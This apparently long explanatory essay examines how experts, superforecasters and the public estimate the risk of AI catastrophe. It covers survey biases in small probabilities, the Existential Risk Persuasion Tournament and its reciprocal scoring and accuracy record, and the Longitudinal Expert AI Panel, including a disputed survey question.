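These gaps matter for P(doom) because many estimates stop at 2100, and the 2023 forecasts for tasks and occupations fall on either side of that year. Someone might think that advanced AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe before 2100 if it arrives by then. They would put the overall risk at 14% if they gave it a 70% chance of arriving by then, and at 8% if they gave it a 40% chance. Answering a few questions about surgeons could move their estimate from one figure towards the other without changing their view of how dangerous AI is.

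### Why small probabilities tend to come out too large

Answers can be biased upward or downward even when nobody has suggested a number. A person who thinks the chance of an event is 0.1% can easily answer ten percentage points too high, but cannot answer more than a tenth of a point too low. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* calls this an end-of-scale effect. It tends to make a group's average answer too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones.

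*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) develops a more general version. It proposes that people judge a probability by recalling cases and counting how many fit, but misread each case with some small probability d. If the true proportion is p, they correctly count a share (1 − d) of the cases that fit and wrongly count a share d of those that don't. Their average estimate is therefore

(1 − d)p + d(1 − p) = (1 − 2d)p + d

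With an error rate of 5%, an event that never happens gets an average estimate of 5%, and one that happens 0.1% of the time gets 5.1%. An event that happens half the time still gets 50%. The 5% error rate is only an illustration, and it doesn't show that the 5% in surveys of AI researchers is pure noise. But under this model, a group could report a noticeable risk even when its members have almost no reason to believe in one.

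For any two events, the probability of A plus the probability of B must equal the probability of both plus the probability of at least one. The model predicts that people's average estimates should obey this rule even if each estimate is wrong, because the d in each estimate appears twice on each side of the equation and cancels out. In one experiment, 83 people estimated these probabilities for 12 pairs of weather events, such as windy and frosty weather, and their averages came close to obeying the rule. However, windy and frosty days are easier to count than catastrophes. Someone judging AI risk may be counting imagined futures, and nobody knows whether those work the same way as memories.

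If the model does apply, the loss-of-control result in the AI Impacts surveys is also harder to explain. Noise with the same error rate would raise the averages for both the broad and the narrow outcome, but it could not make the narrow outcome's average higher than the broad one's.

Noise also inflates a total when someone splits an event into parts, because each part's estimate has its own error. If an event has a true probability of 10% and the error rate is 5%, people asked about the whole event would say 14% on average. If a researcher divided it into three separate causes and added up the answers, the total would be 24%. Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler found a similar pattern when they asked students about causes of death. Students put the share of deaths from natural causes at 58%, but when other students gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and other natural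 causes, these added up to 73%. A survey that asks separately about AI takeover, terrorists using AI and wars started by AI is likely to get a higher total than one that asks about AI catastrophe as a whole. Naming the parts may also remind people of dangers they had forgotten, so the higher total could be more accurate.

The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin found that people often say "50%" to mean that they have no idea, rather than to state a probability. A few such answers can raise the mean a lot when most people give 1% or 5%. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* tries to prevent this by telling participants that 50% means an event is as likely as not. It also tells them that 0% means the event is certain never to happen. A careful participant who believes the risk is one in a million might therefore avoid 0% and type 1%, which is ten thousand times too high.

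Forecasting practice may do little to correct this. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) used 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to test how rounding probabilities into a few broad categories, such as "likely" and "unlikely", affects accuracy. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, so the finer distinctions contained information. But differences among very small probabilities barely affect the Brier score. A person who believes a risk is one in a million but says 1% expects an extra penalty of about 0.0001, the same as a person who believes 50% but says 51%. Forecasters can therefore get excellent scores for years without learning to distinguish one in a thousand from one in a million.

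*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that people generally find a risk of "5%" less alarming than "1 in 20 people", and "1 in 20" less alarming than "5 in 100". Someone who wants to express mild concern might therefore give a smaller probability in the 1-in-X format than as a percentage. This effect is in the same direction as the drop in the institute's survey, but it seems unlikely to explain more than a small part of the 750,000-fold difference.

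### Whether experts would change their answers too

An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the format probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public. Most of the experts had already formed views on the risks, and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities, so they should find it easier to convert between formats. The employee admitted that the institute had paid little attention to this effect when designing the tournament and that the size of the effect had surprised everyone there.

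A critic agreed that experts' answers would probably change less, but said nobody knew how much less. If the switch lowered the superforecasters' median for AI extinction a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold, both would still have fallen by a smaller factor than the public's. The medians would then be about 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000. Both risks would look remote, and the two groups would almost agree. By September 2024 the institute had not repeated the experiment with either group.

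Some evidence favours the employee. Hadshar, in an account written with the institute, reports that the superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million. They answered in percentages, so the format did not stop them from giving very small numbers when they thought such numbers were right. Experts can also do this to some extent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave 0.08% for a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2030 if progress is slow, so the experts' higher answers for 2100 are less likely to come only from a reluctance to type decimals.

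Question wording and answer format can affect experts' answers too. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes specialists in cancer of the oesophagus who had to mark several probabilities on one line, labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1. They were uncomfortable with it and seemed to space their marks to make the line look neat. Asking them to imagine 100 patients did not solve the problem, because the disease is rare in the Netherlands and they found it hard to picture 100 patients with the same unusual features. Experts on AI risk have no comparable cases to picture. The AI Impacts results on dates are more direct evidence, since they show that wording can shift AI researchers' forecasts about AI by decades.

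Experts' existing opinions also make a test harder to interpret. Someone who has already told interviewers that their P(doom) is 5% can convert that to "1 in 20" without thinking about the question again, so the two answers would match only because the expert remembered the first. Since interviewers nearly always ask for a percentage, the format may also have influenced that first answer. A more revealing experiment would recruit AI researchers who have never stated a figure and randomly assign them a format, with or without examples. It could also ask about rare events with known frequencies, to test whether the format that lowers their estimates of extinction makes those other estimates more accurate.

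## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its record so far

The experts and superforecasters who gave 3% and 0.38% for human extinction caused by AI had far more time to think than survey respondents do. They took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants forecast threats to humanity, wrote out their reasons and tried to change each other's minds. Some of their shorter-range questions now have answers, which allows a first check on their accuracy.

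### Who took part

Summaries of the tournament differ on how many superforecasters and experts took part. The tournament's full report gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. A post by Hadshar and the institute reverses these numbers, while Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes 170 people divided evenly between the two groups. The post's own table supports the report, because it lists answers on AI from 88 superforecasters, more than the 80 the post says took part.

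The experts were 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate, plus 15 people who study long-run risks in general. The institute contacted university departments, laboratories and think tanks, and a notice titled *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. About 500 people applied, and research assistants decided which of them were experts. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris that this was in many ways a convenience sample of people willing to spend four months on the project.

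About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, as readers noted in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Effective altruists have long campaigned about existential risk, so these links could have raised the experts' estimates. But the AI experts gave extinction a 3% chance, which doesn't look unusually high beside the 5% that AI Impacts' much broader sample gave for extinction or a similar loss of human power.

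Self-selection also affected the superforecasters. Three of them turned Karger down because they thought the experts were wrong about these dangers and didn't expect to enjoy the exercise. Those who joined may therefore be more worried than superforecasters in general.

Superforecasters earned their reputation in earlier tournaments, on questions that would be settled within a year or two, such as who would win a foreign election or what gold would cost. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) notes that they make up about 1.5% of a group of volunteers, selected afterwards for their accuracy. Their combined forecasts had an error score of 0.146, against 0.195 for those of ordinary participants. Luck plays a part in any single high finish, but Karger says research has found that superforecasters stay accurate over time on short-range questions. They have no comparable record on events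 that are decades away or have never happened.

### Four stages and three kinds of prize

The institute spent about six months writing definitions, so that people who disagreed would at least be disagreeing about the same event. "Extinction", for example, included any fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The tournament then had four stages:

1. Each person forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
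2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and everyone could revise their forecasts after discussion.
3. The organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, which discussed the questions again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could make final changes.

Participants wrote more than five million words of explanation. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash.

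Every participant forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and answered a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions. For these, the institute set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 and used a proper scoring rule, so participants had a reason to report what they believed.

On the long-range questions, participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the superforecasters would say and what the experts would say. Only those two predictions could earn them money, because a bonus due in 2100 would not motivate anyone.

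On the long-range questions, the tournament rewarded accuracy only in participants' predictions of other people's forecasts. Hadshar's post lists incentives for accuracy among the tournament's advantages over ordinary surveys, but the medians it reports, including the 3% and the 0.38%, come from participants' own forecasts, which earned them nothing.

### How reciprocal scoring works

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting each other's answers. In the version that Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reciprocal Scoring*, the organiser recruits forecasters with good records and divides them into two groups that work separately. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median answer, and the closest predictions win the largest prizes. A forecaster who expects the other group to work hard and get close to the truth can best predict its answer by working out the truth.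 Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, meaning a choice people can settle on without communicating because each expects the others to make it.

People could also settle on a bad answer. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three agree. They might all say zero without doing any work, all find 100 million in a quick search, or all reach 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by switching alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the serious work, and that everyone who does it reaches the same answer, then 500 million is the only answer that can win the prize.

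After months of effort, the tournament's AI experts and superforecasters still had medians that differed by a factor of eight, so hard work does not lead everyone to the same answer on AI risk. An expert who had done the work and reached 20% would know that most other participants had done it too and reached a much lower figure.

The paper includes a model that shows what such a person would do if they had to give a single number. Suppose they care about being right with weight α and about the prize with weight π, and that the penalty for missing either target grows with the square of the distance. Their best answer is then

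f = (α × own estimate + π × expected answer of the others) ÷ (α + π)

If a forecaster's own estimate is 20%, they expect the others to say 2%, and the two weights are equal, they should report 11%. If they care only about the prize, they should report 2%. The paper's model avoids this conflict by assuming that everyone's evidence is noisy but centred on the truth, so a forecaster has no reason to expect others to answer differently. If everyone's evidence is biased in the same direction, the prize goes to whoever best matches the shared mistake. The tournament reduced this problem by collecting people's own forecasts separately, so nobody had to shift those forecasts towards the group's to win.

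Karger and Monrad's team also considered forecasters who know something the other group doesn't, and who would earn more by leaving it out of their forecasts. They suggest using large groups. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This works for facts, but all 50 people can hear an argument about AI without any of them being convinced. A forecaster who finds the argument persuasive would still earn more by leaving it out.

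In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. They asked 1,284 members of the public to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The first competed for $100 prizes for accuracy, the second competed for $100 prizes for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters, and the third entered a draw in which accuracy made no difference. On the main measure, the first two groups did about equally well, and both did better than the third. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, the first group did slightly better than the second.

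The experiment also included 17 superforecasters, who did better than any of these groups on the main measure. They also spent a median of 135 minutes on the survey, compared with 41 for the people paid for accuracy.

These results show that reciprocal scoring can motivate people to make an effort, but not that it leads to the truth about extinction. Superforecasters are good at predicting things like next month's oil price, so a person trying to match them has to think about oil. Nobody knows whether superforecasters are good at predicting extinction, so matching them might not bring a forecaster any closer to the right answer. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock make a more modest case for such methods, arguing that even if the gains were limited to planning one to five years ahead, the expected number of lives saved would be massive.

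### The forecasts for AI

Hadshar reports these medians from the end of the tournament. "Catastrophe" means that AI causes the death of more than 10% of people within five years.

| Event and group | Answers | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
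| Extinction, AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Both groups thought that an AI catastrophe would probably leave survivors, and both saw more danger after 2050 than before. The experts' median probability of catastrophe by 2100 was nearly six times the superforecasters', and their median for extinction was eight times as high. The gap in percentage points was larger for catastrophe (about 10) than for extinction (2.6).

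The comparison that matters depends on how the forecasts are used. A cost-benefit calculation multiplies the probability of a catastrophe by the damage it would cause, so an eightfold difference in probability becomes an eightfold difference in expected damage. When Clancy used the tournament's forecasts of biological catastrophes to judge whether faster science is worth its risks, the results depended heavily on whether the forecasts came from experts or superforecasters.

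The groups agreed much more closely on how the risks compare. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38% from AI and 0.074% from nuclear war. The AI experts gave 3% for AI, and the nuclear experts gave about 0.55% for nuclear war. Both pairs of estimates make AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. For natural causes such as asteroids, where the geological record provides a base rate, both groups gave about 0.004%, so the experts did not give higher numbers for every risk.

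Individuals' estimates were also highly correlated across topics, so people who gave higher figures for AI tended to give higher figures for engineered diseases and nuclear war. They may think civilisation is fragile, which would be a sensible reason to worry about several dangers at once. AI could also raise the other risks directly, for example by helping someone design a pathogen. But the same pattern would appear if some people were gloomier than others or more willing to give large numbers. Karger thinks the tournament's data cannot distinguish between these explanations. If temperament explains much of the correlation, then part of the disagreement about AI comes from temperament rather than different beliefs about AI.

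Participants' written reasons suggest where the rest of the disagreement lies. Sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, that millions of people live in remote places an AI would have little reason to reach, and that humans would defend themselves. More worried participants replied that an AI might use engineered diseases or technologies not yet invented, and might need to succeed only once. Experts and superforecasters were closer on when advanced AI would arrive, with medians of 2046 and 2060 respectively. They also disagreed sharply about its economic effects. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

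Participants could give AI catastrophe a low probability and still think it worth spending money to prevent. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

The participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the top fifth by reciprocal score, the median estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for the 16 superforecasters and 0.24% for the five AI experts. If people who predict others' answers well also predict events well, this is evidence that the risk is low.

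A less interesting explanation is that people often assume others think as they do. Suppose three experts put the risk at 0.3%, 3% and 30%, and each guesses that the superforecasters' median equals their own estimate. The expert who said 0.3% comes closest to the true median of 0.38% and gets the best score, without knowing anything special about AI or superforecasters. Karger and colleagues found something similar in the tournament, where the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

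Superforecasters also had a social advantage. They beat the experts at predicting superforecasters' answers, but the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' answers. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, so they could know what their colleagues think without being better judges of AI.

### Why so few people changed their minds

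The gap between the two groups' median probabilities of human extinction from AI by 2100 roughly halved in percentage points between the first stage and the last, but the experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris not to put much weight even on this change. The usual test of statistical significance treats forecasts as independent, but the participants had spent months talking to each other. News about AI during those months may also have changed the experts' forecasts.

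Many participants dropped out before the end. One reader of the institute's report gave the dropout rates as 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. If those rates are right, about 72 superforecasters finished, so at least 16 of the 88 whose answers are included in the AI medians left early. The share among experts is probably larger. People who had left could no longer be persuaded, so the medians may understate how much full participation would have changed minds.

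The same reader suspected that the experts who volunteered were unusual. Superforecasters enter tournaments as a hobby, but it is odd for a busy scientist to spend months debating existential risk with strangers. Scientists who agree to do so may be more open to unconventional ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. The reader suggested giving participants a personality test and recruiting a comparison group of academics from unrelated fields.

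Several participants blamed the format. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics and found that feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details. Their team felt like a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another had often changed their mind in conversation but doubted they ever had in a comment thread. A third recalled that by the time experts and superforecasters met, everyone had been participating for months and nobody was required to post.

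Participants also doubted that the other side knew enough. One sceptic thought most people worried about AI had only a superficial understanding of machine learning, and another participant made a similar complaint about the sceptics. Better conversations might not have helped much, though, since a later, more intensive debate between the two sides also produced little agreement.

Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when a wrong forecast would not embarrass them for decades. As support, the researchers note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Someone who sincerely believed that AI will become dangerous only after 2030 would also forecast this way. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need questions on which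 the worried participants expect something unusual to happen soon.

### The first 38 results

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. On the AI questions, both groups had expected much slower progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what actually happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

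| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. This is a clear advantage, but it amounts to less than four separate successes, because the results all depended on the rapid improvement of language models. Anyone who saw that improvement coming would have done better on every one.

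On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had also expected faster change than the superforecasters on AI, which made their forecasts more accurate there.

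Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but still no more accurate than extending current trends.

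The simple methods did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Forecasts that assume no change also score well on catastrophes until one happens. A good score over three fairly calm years may therefore be weak evidence of someone's ability to recognise a rare disaster in advance.

The institute had hoped to use the accuracy of participants' short-range forecasts to decide whose long-range estimates to trust. But accuracy had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of any of the risks by 2100, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently give higher or lower estimates than the least accurate.

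This doesn't prove that skill is irrelevant. The participants were all fairly good forecasters, and the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, so any correlation with skill would be hard to detect. The questions were also not well suited to testing for one. Karger found that the third of participants most worried about AI and the least worried third made similar forecasts for the next few years, so the outcomes are little help in judging which group is right about 2100.

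Other forecasters with good records give higher estimates than the tournament's superforecasters did. Samotsvety, a small team known for winning forecasting competitions, put the risk from AI much higher, but its figure came from 13 people and assumed that no other catastrophe would happen before sufficiently powerful AI arrived. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, gave 3.99% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 1.9% for extinction, compared with the superforecasters' 2.13% and 0.38%. One of the institute's readers noticed that Samotsvety and Metaculus had both done especially well in a separate forecasting contest. The reader admitted that this was a tiny sample from overlapping communities, but the result still counts against the idea that skilled forecasters as a class consider the risk negligible.

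### What underestimating AI progress implies about risk

If superforecasters underestimated AI's abilities, whether they also underestimated its dangers depends on why their risk estimates were low. Recent progress has undermined much of the argument that AI would remain too weak to threaten anyone this century. It has not undermined the argument that killing every human would be too hard even for a very capable AI, because an Olympiad gold medal is not evidence that AI could kill people on remote islands.

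A survey after the tournament gives some idea of how much the speed of progress mattered to participants' forecasts. The institute asked them to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1% under that assumption, compared with 0.225% for extinction from AI without it. Even the higher figure was below the 2% that the AI experts in the survey gave without the assumption. The assumption may have raised the superforecasters' estimates of extinction from AI by less than these figures suggest, because the new question covered extinction from any cause.

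The errors could matter in a more general way. A forecaster who gave 2.3% to something that happened three years later has a reason to trust their other small probabilities less. This need not mean adopting the experts' view. A superforecaster at 0.38% who decided that there was a one-in-four chance that the experts' 3% was the better estimate would move to about 1%:

0.75 × 0.38% + 0.25 × 3% ≈ 1.0%

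Fast progress has also produced some evidence for the sceptics. AI systems can now do things that most participants thought unlikely by this date, and no AI catastrophe has followed. Anyone who expected systems this capable to be lethal should lower their estimate, but people who expected the danger to come from much stronger systems can reasonably keep theirs.

### How little a few quiet years can show

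It may seem that time will settle the argument, since every year without a catastrophe favours the people who gave low estimates. It does, but extremely slowly. Take one forecaster who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% per decade and another who puts it at 0.1%, and assume that each thinks the risk is the same every year. Their probabilities of getting through five years without a catastrophe are

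√0.900 ≈ 0.949 and √0.999 ≈ 0.9995

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two forecasters by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. Here the ratio is about 0.95, so five quiet years reduce the odds in favour of the worried forecaster by about 5%. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right would now give the sceptic a 51.3% chance of being right. At this rate, that person would need about 66 quiet years to consider the sceptic twice as likely to be right.

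A catastrophe within those five years would shift the odds about a hundredfold in the other direction, so only a catastrophe could settle the argument quickly.

The tournament's own forecasts for 2030 would be even harder to tell apart, because both groups expected most of the risk to come later. The experts gave a 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by then, and the superforecasters gave 0.01%. If no catastrophe happens by 2030, the odds that the superforecasters were right rather than the experts will rise by about a third of one percent.

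Other questions due in 2030 could be more informative, though they concern AI progress rather than danger. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, so a yes would multiply the odds in the experts' favour by nine.

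## Estimates conditional on how fast AI advances

The forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated how fast AI would improve. Nobody can tell how much that mistake affected their estimates of catastrophe, because a single probability combines a guess about how capable AI will become with a guess about how dangerous it will then be. The Forecasting Research Institute separates the two guesses in its next large project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), by asking how likely a catastrophe is if AI advances slowly and how likely it is if AI advances fast.

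### The panel and its scenarios

LEAP is a series of roughly monthly surveys that began in the summer of 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), it will run for three years. Many of the same people answer each time, which helps researchers tell a change of opinion from a change in who replied. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Of the experts, 97 were research staff at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry. LEAP defines experts much more broadly than AI Impacts did, which counted only people who publish AI research.

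The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 of the experts and superforecasters who had answered the first survey also answered the eighth in the spring of 2026. The ninth survey, on catastrophic risks, began eight days after the eighth closed, so it probably had a similar number of respondents.

Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can write a respectable short story but not a good novel. It can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, but it rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. Household robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans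 at mental and physical work, and develops new cures for cancer by itself.

The scenarios describe what AI can do cheaply and reliably, whether or not anyone uses it. A world where governments banned most uses of very capable AI would still count as a world of rapid progress.

### The risk under slow and rapid progress

Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10% of people within five years. It published the median expert's answers for slow and rapid progress. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the medians for the same event with no assumption about the speed of progress.

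| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | All things considered | If progress is rapid | Rapid divided by slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 5 |

According to the institute's summary, risk is roughly five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. That matches the estimates for 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 estimates differ by a factor of more than twelve, probably because the scenarios only cover the years up to 2030. The AI in the slow scenario, which needs help with a dishwasher, is very unlikely to kill 800 million people in 2030, but its successors could be far more capable by 2100. Slow progress until 2030 may therefore only delay much of the danger.

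Although AI had improved much faster than expected since the 2022 tournament, LEAP's experts gave lower figures than the tournament's AI experts, who put the chance of nearly the same event at 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. The tournament's figures came from 30 AI specialists, while LEAP's include economists and think tank staff, so the change in who answered could easily hide a change in opinion.

The institute also asked about catastrophes from any cause. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 15% if AI progress is rapid, compared with 10% for one caused by AI. The institute then divided each expert's estimate of the AI risk by their estimate of the total risk. The median share was about two-thirds if progress is rapid and 30% if it is slow. Some experts gave AI a large share because they thought it would play a part in almost any future catastrophe. Others thought the main dangers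 unrelated to AI were also substantial.

### Why the medians can't be combined

If one person gives a probability of rapid progress, the law of total probability can combine their risk estimates for slow and rapid progress into an overall risk. This doesn't work for medians, because the person in the middle on one question may be near the end on another. Here are three imaginary panellists who think progress must be either slow or rapid.

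| Panellist | Chance of rapid progress | Catastrophe if slow | Catastrophe if rapid | Catastrophe overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10% | 2% | 10% | 2.8% |
| Ben | 50% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Cara | 30% | 4% | 40% | 14.8% |
| Median | 30% | 2% | 10% | 2.8% |

Combining the three medians gives

0.30 × 10% + 0.70 × 2% = 4.4%

which is over one and a half times the true median of 2.8%. Using means doesn't solve the problem, since combining the mean answers gives 6.6% when the mean of the overall estimates is 6.2%.

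The panel's real figures have the same problem. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the 2030 medians would imply a 24% chance of rapid progress, the 2050 medians 25% and the 2100 medians 38%. These percentages should be equal, because "rapid" refers to progress by the end of 2030 in every row. Leaving out the moderate scenario may explain some of the mismatch, but medians can be inconsistent with each other even when every scenario is included.

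The sound method is to calculate each person's overall estimate and then take the median. That requires each person's probability of rapid progress, and the institute's first attempt to measure this went wrong.

### The misreported 23%

The institute asked panellists to predict what percentage of LEAP's members would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. In November 2025, the institute reported these figures as the chances of each scenario by 2030, which it had not asked panellists to estimate.

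Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A footnote in the institute's report had added to the confusion by describing the answers as the probability that panellists would choose each scenario. The forum user titotal then took up the criticism and worked through the arithmetic in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025).

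Take someone who thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be rapid. If it is, they think the panel is 90% likely to choose "rapid". If it isn't, they think the panel is 20% likely to choose "rapid" anyway. The probability they should give to the panel choosing "rapid" is

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.36

So a person who puts the probability at 23% should answer 36%. Even if they didn't think the panel favours "rapid", and gave it a 10% chance of being wrong in either direction, their answer would be 28%, still above 23%.

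The best prediction of a share of votes also depends on how the institute scores it. Suppose the same person expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% if it is not. The institute's penalty grows with the square of the error, so the best answer is the probability-weighted average, which is again 36%. If the penalty were the size of the error, the best answer would be 20%, the share they expect in the more likely case.

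Readers can infer little from the published number about how likely respondents think rapid progress is. With the same opinion of the panel, someone who answered 23% after doing the calculation correctly would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance, while someone who misunderstood the question and gave their own probability would believe the chance was 23%.

Bouchard compares the question to asking what share of volcanologists will say in 2050 that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. The share will almost certainly be close to 0% or 100%, so someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely might predict 100%. Under the institute's scoring rule, however, that person should answer 51%, the same as their probability of an eruption. This works because volcanologists will agree about whether the volcano erupted, whereas panellists may not agree about whether AI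 progress was rapid.

At least one panellist, the superforecaster David Mathers, misunderstood the question. He thought it asked for the chance that a scenario would get the most votes. The question was three and a half pages long, including its descriptions of the scenarios, and didn't end with a reminder of what to predict.

By December 2, 2025, the institute had corrected its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended asking the question this way, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes, so the institute can check the forecasts and reward accuracy. As in reciprocal scoring, forecasters predict other people's answers. Ezra Karger also thought it useful to separate people's own opinions from their view of the group. A panellist who will say "rapid"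 whatever happens may still be able to predict what everyone else will say.

titotal accepted that some questions should be scorable but doubted that a single question could separate a person's view of AI from their view of the panel. Someone who predicts 50% might think that rapid progress is as likely as not and that the panel will recognise it. Someone else might give the same answer because they think panellists will choose at random. A better survey would ask directly for the probability of rapid progress and then add questions about the panel's votes.

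Karger also argued that the error did not greatly affect the report, because several pieces of evidence supported each of its five main findings. titotal agreed that one faulty question out of 18 did not invalidate the rest. But that question was one of only a few about the overall pace of AI progress, and the institute had cited its result twice when it announced the panel.

By the eighth survey, the institute was asking for a probability, but still one about the panel's opinion. The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median date for this was 2050, assuming that such a majority forms at some point. Someone who gave exactly these answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40% (half of 80%), and would not reach 50% until the late 2050s.

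### How far reality has moved from the slow scenario

Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. People who expected AI to stagnate had to choose it as the closest match, and the lack of a slower option may have led others to expect more progress. Bouchard put the chance that AI would have the abilities in the slow scenario by 2030 at well under 0.1%. An author of the report replied that some panellists thought AI already had them.

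The criticism of the design is reasonable, but later events have counted against the prediction. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander (2026) recalls that in the summer of 2026 leading forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, that year. AI has since solved one. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the panel's median expert gave only a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.

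Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

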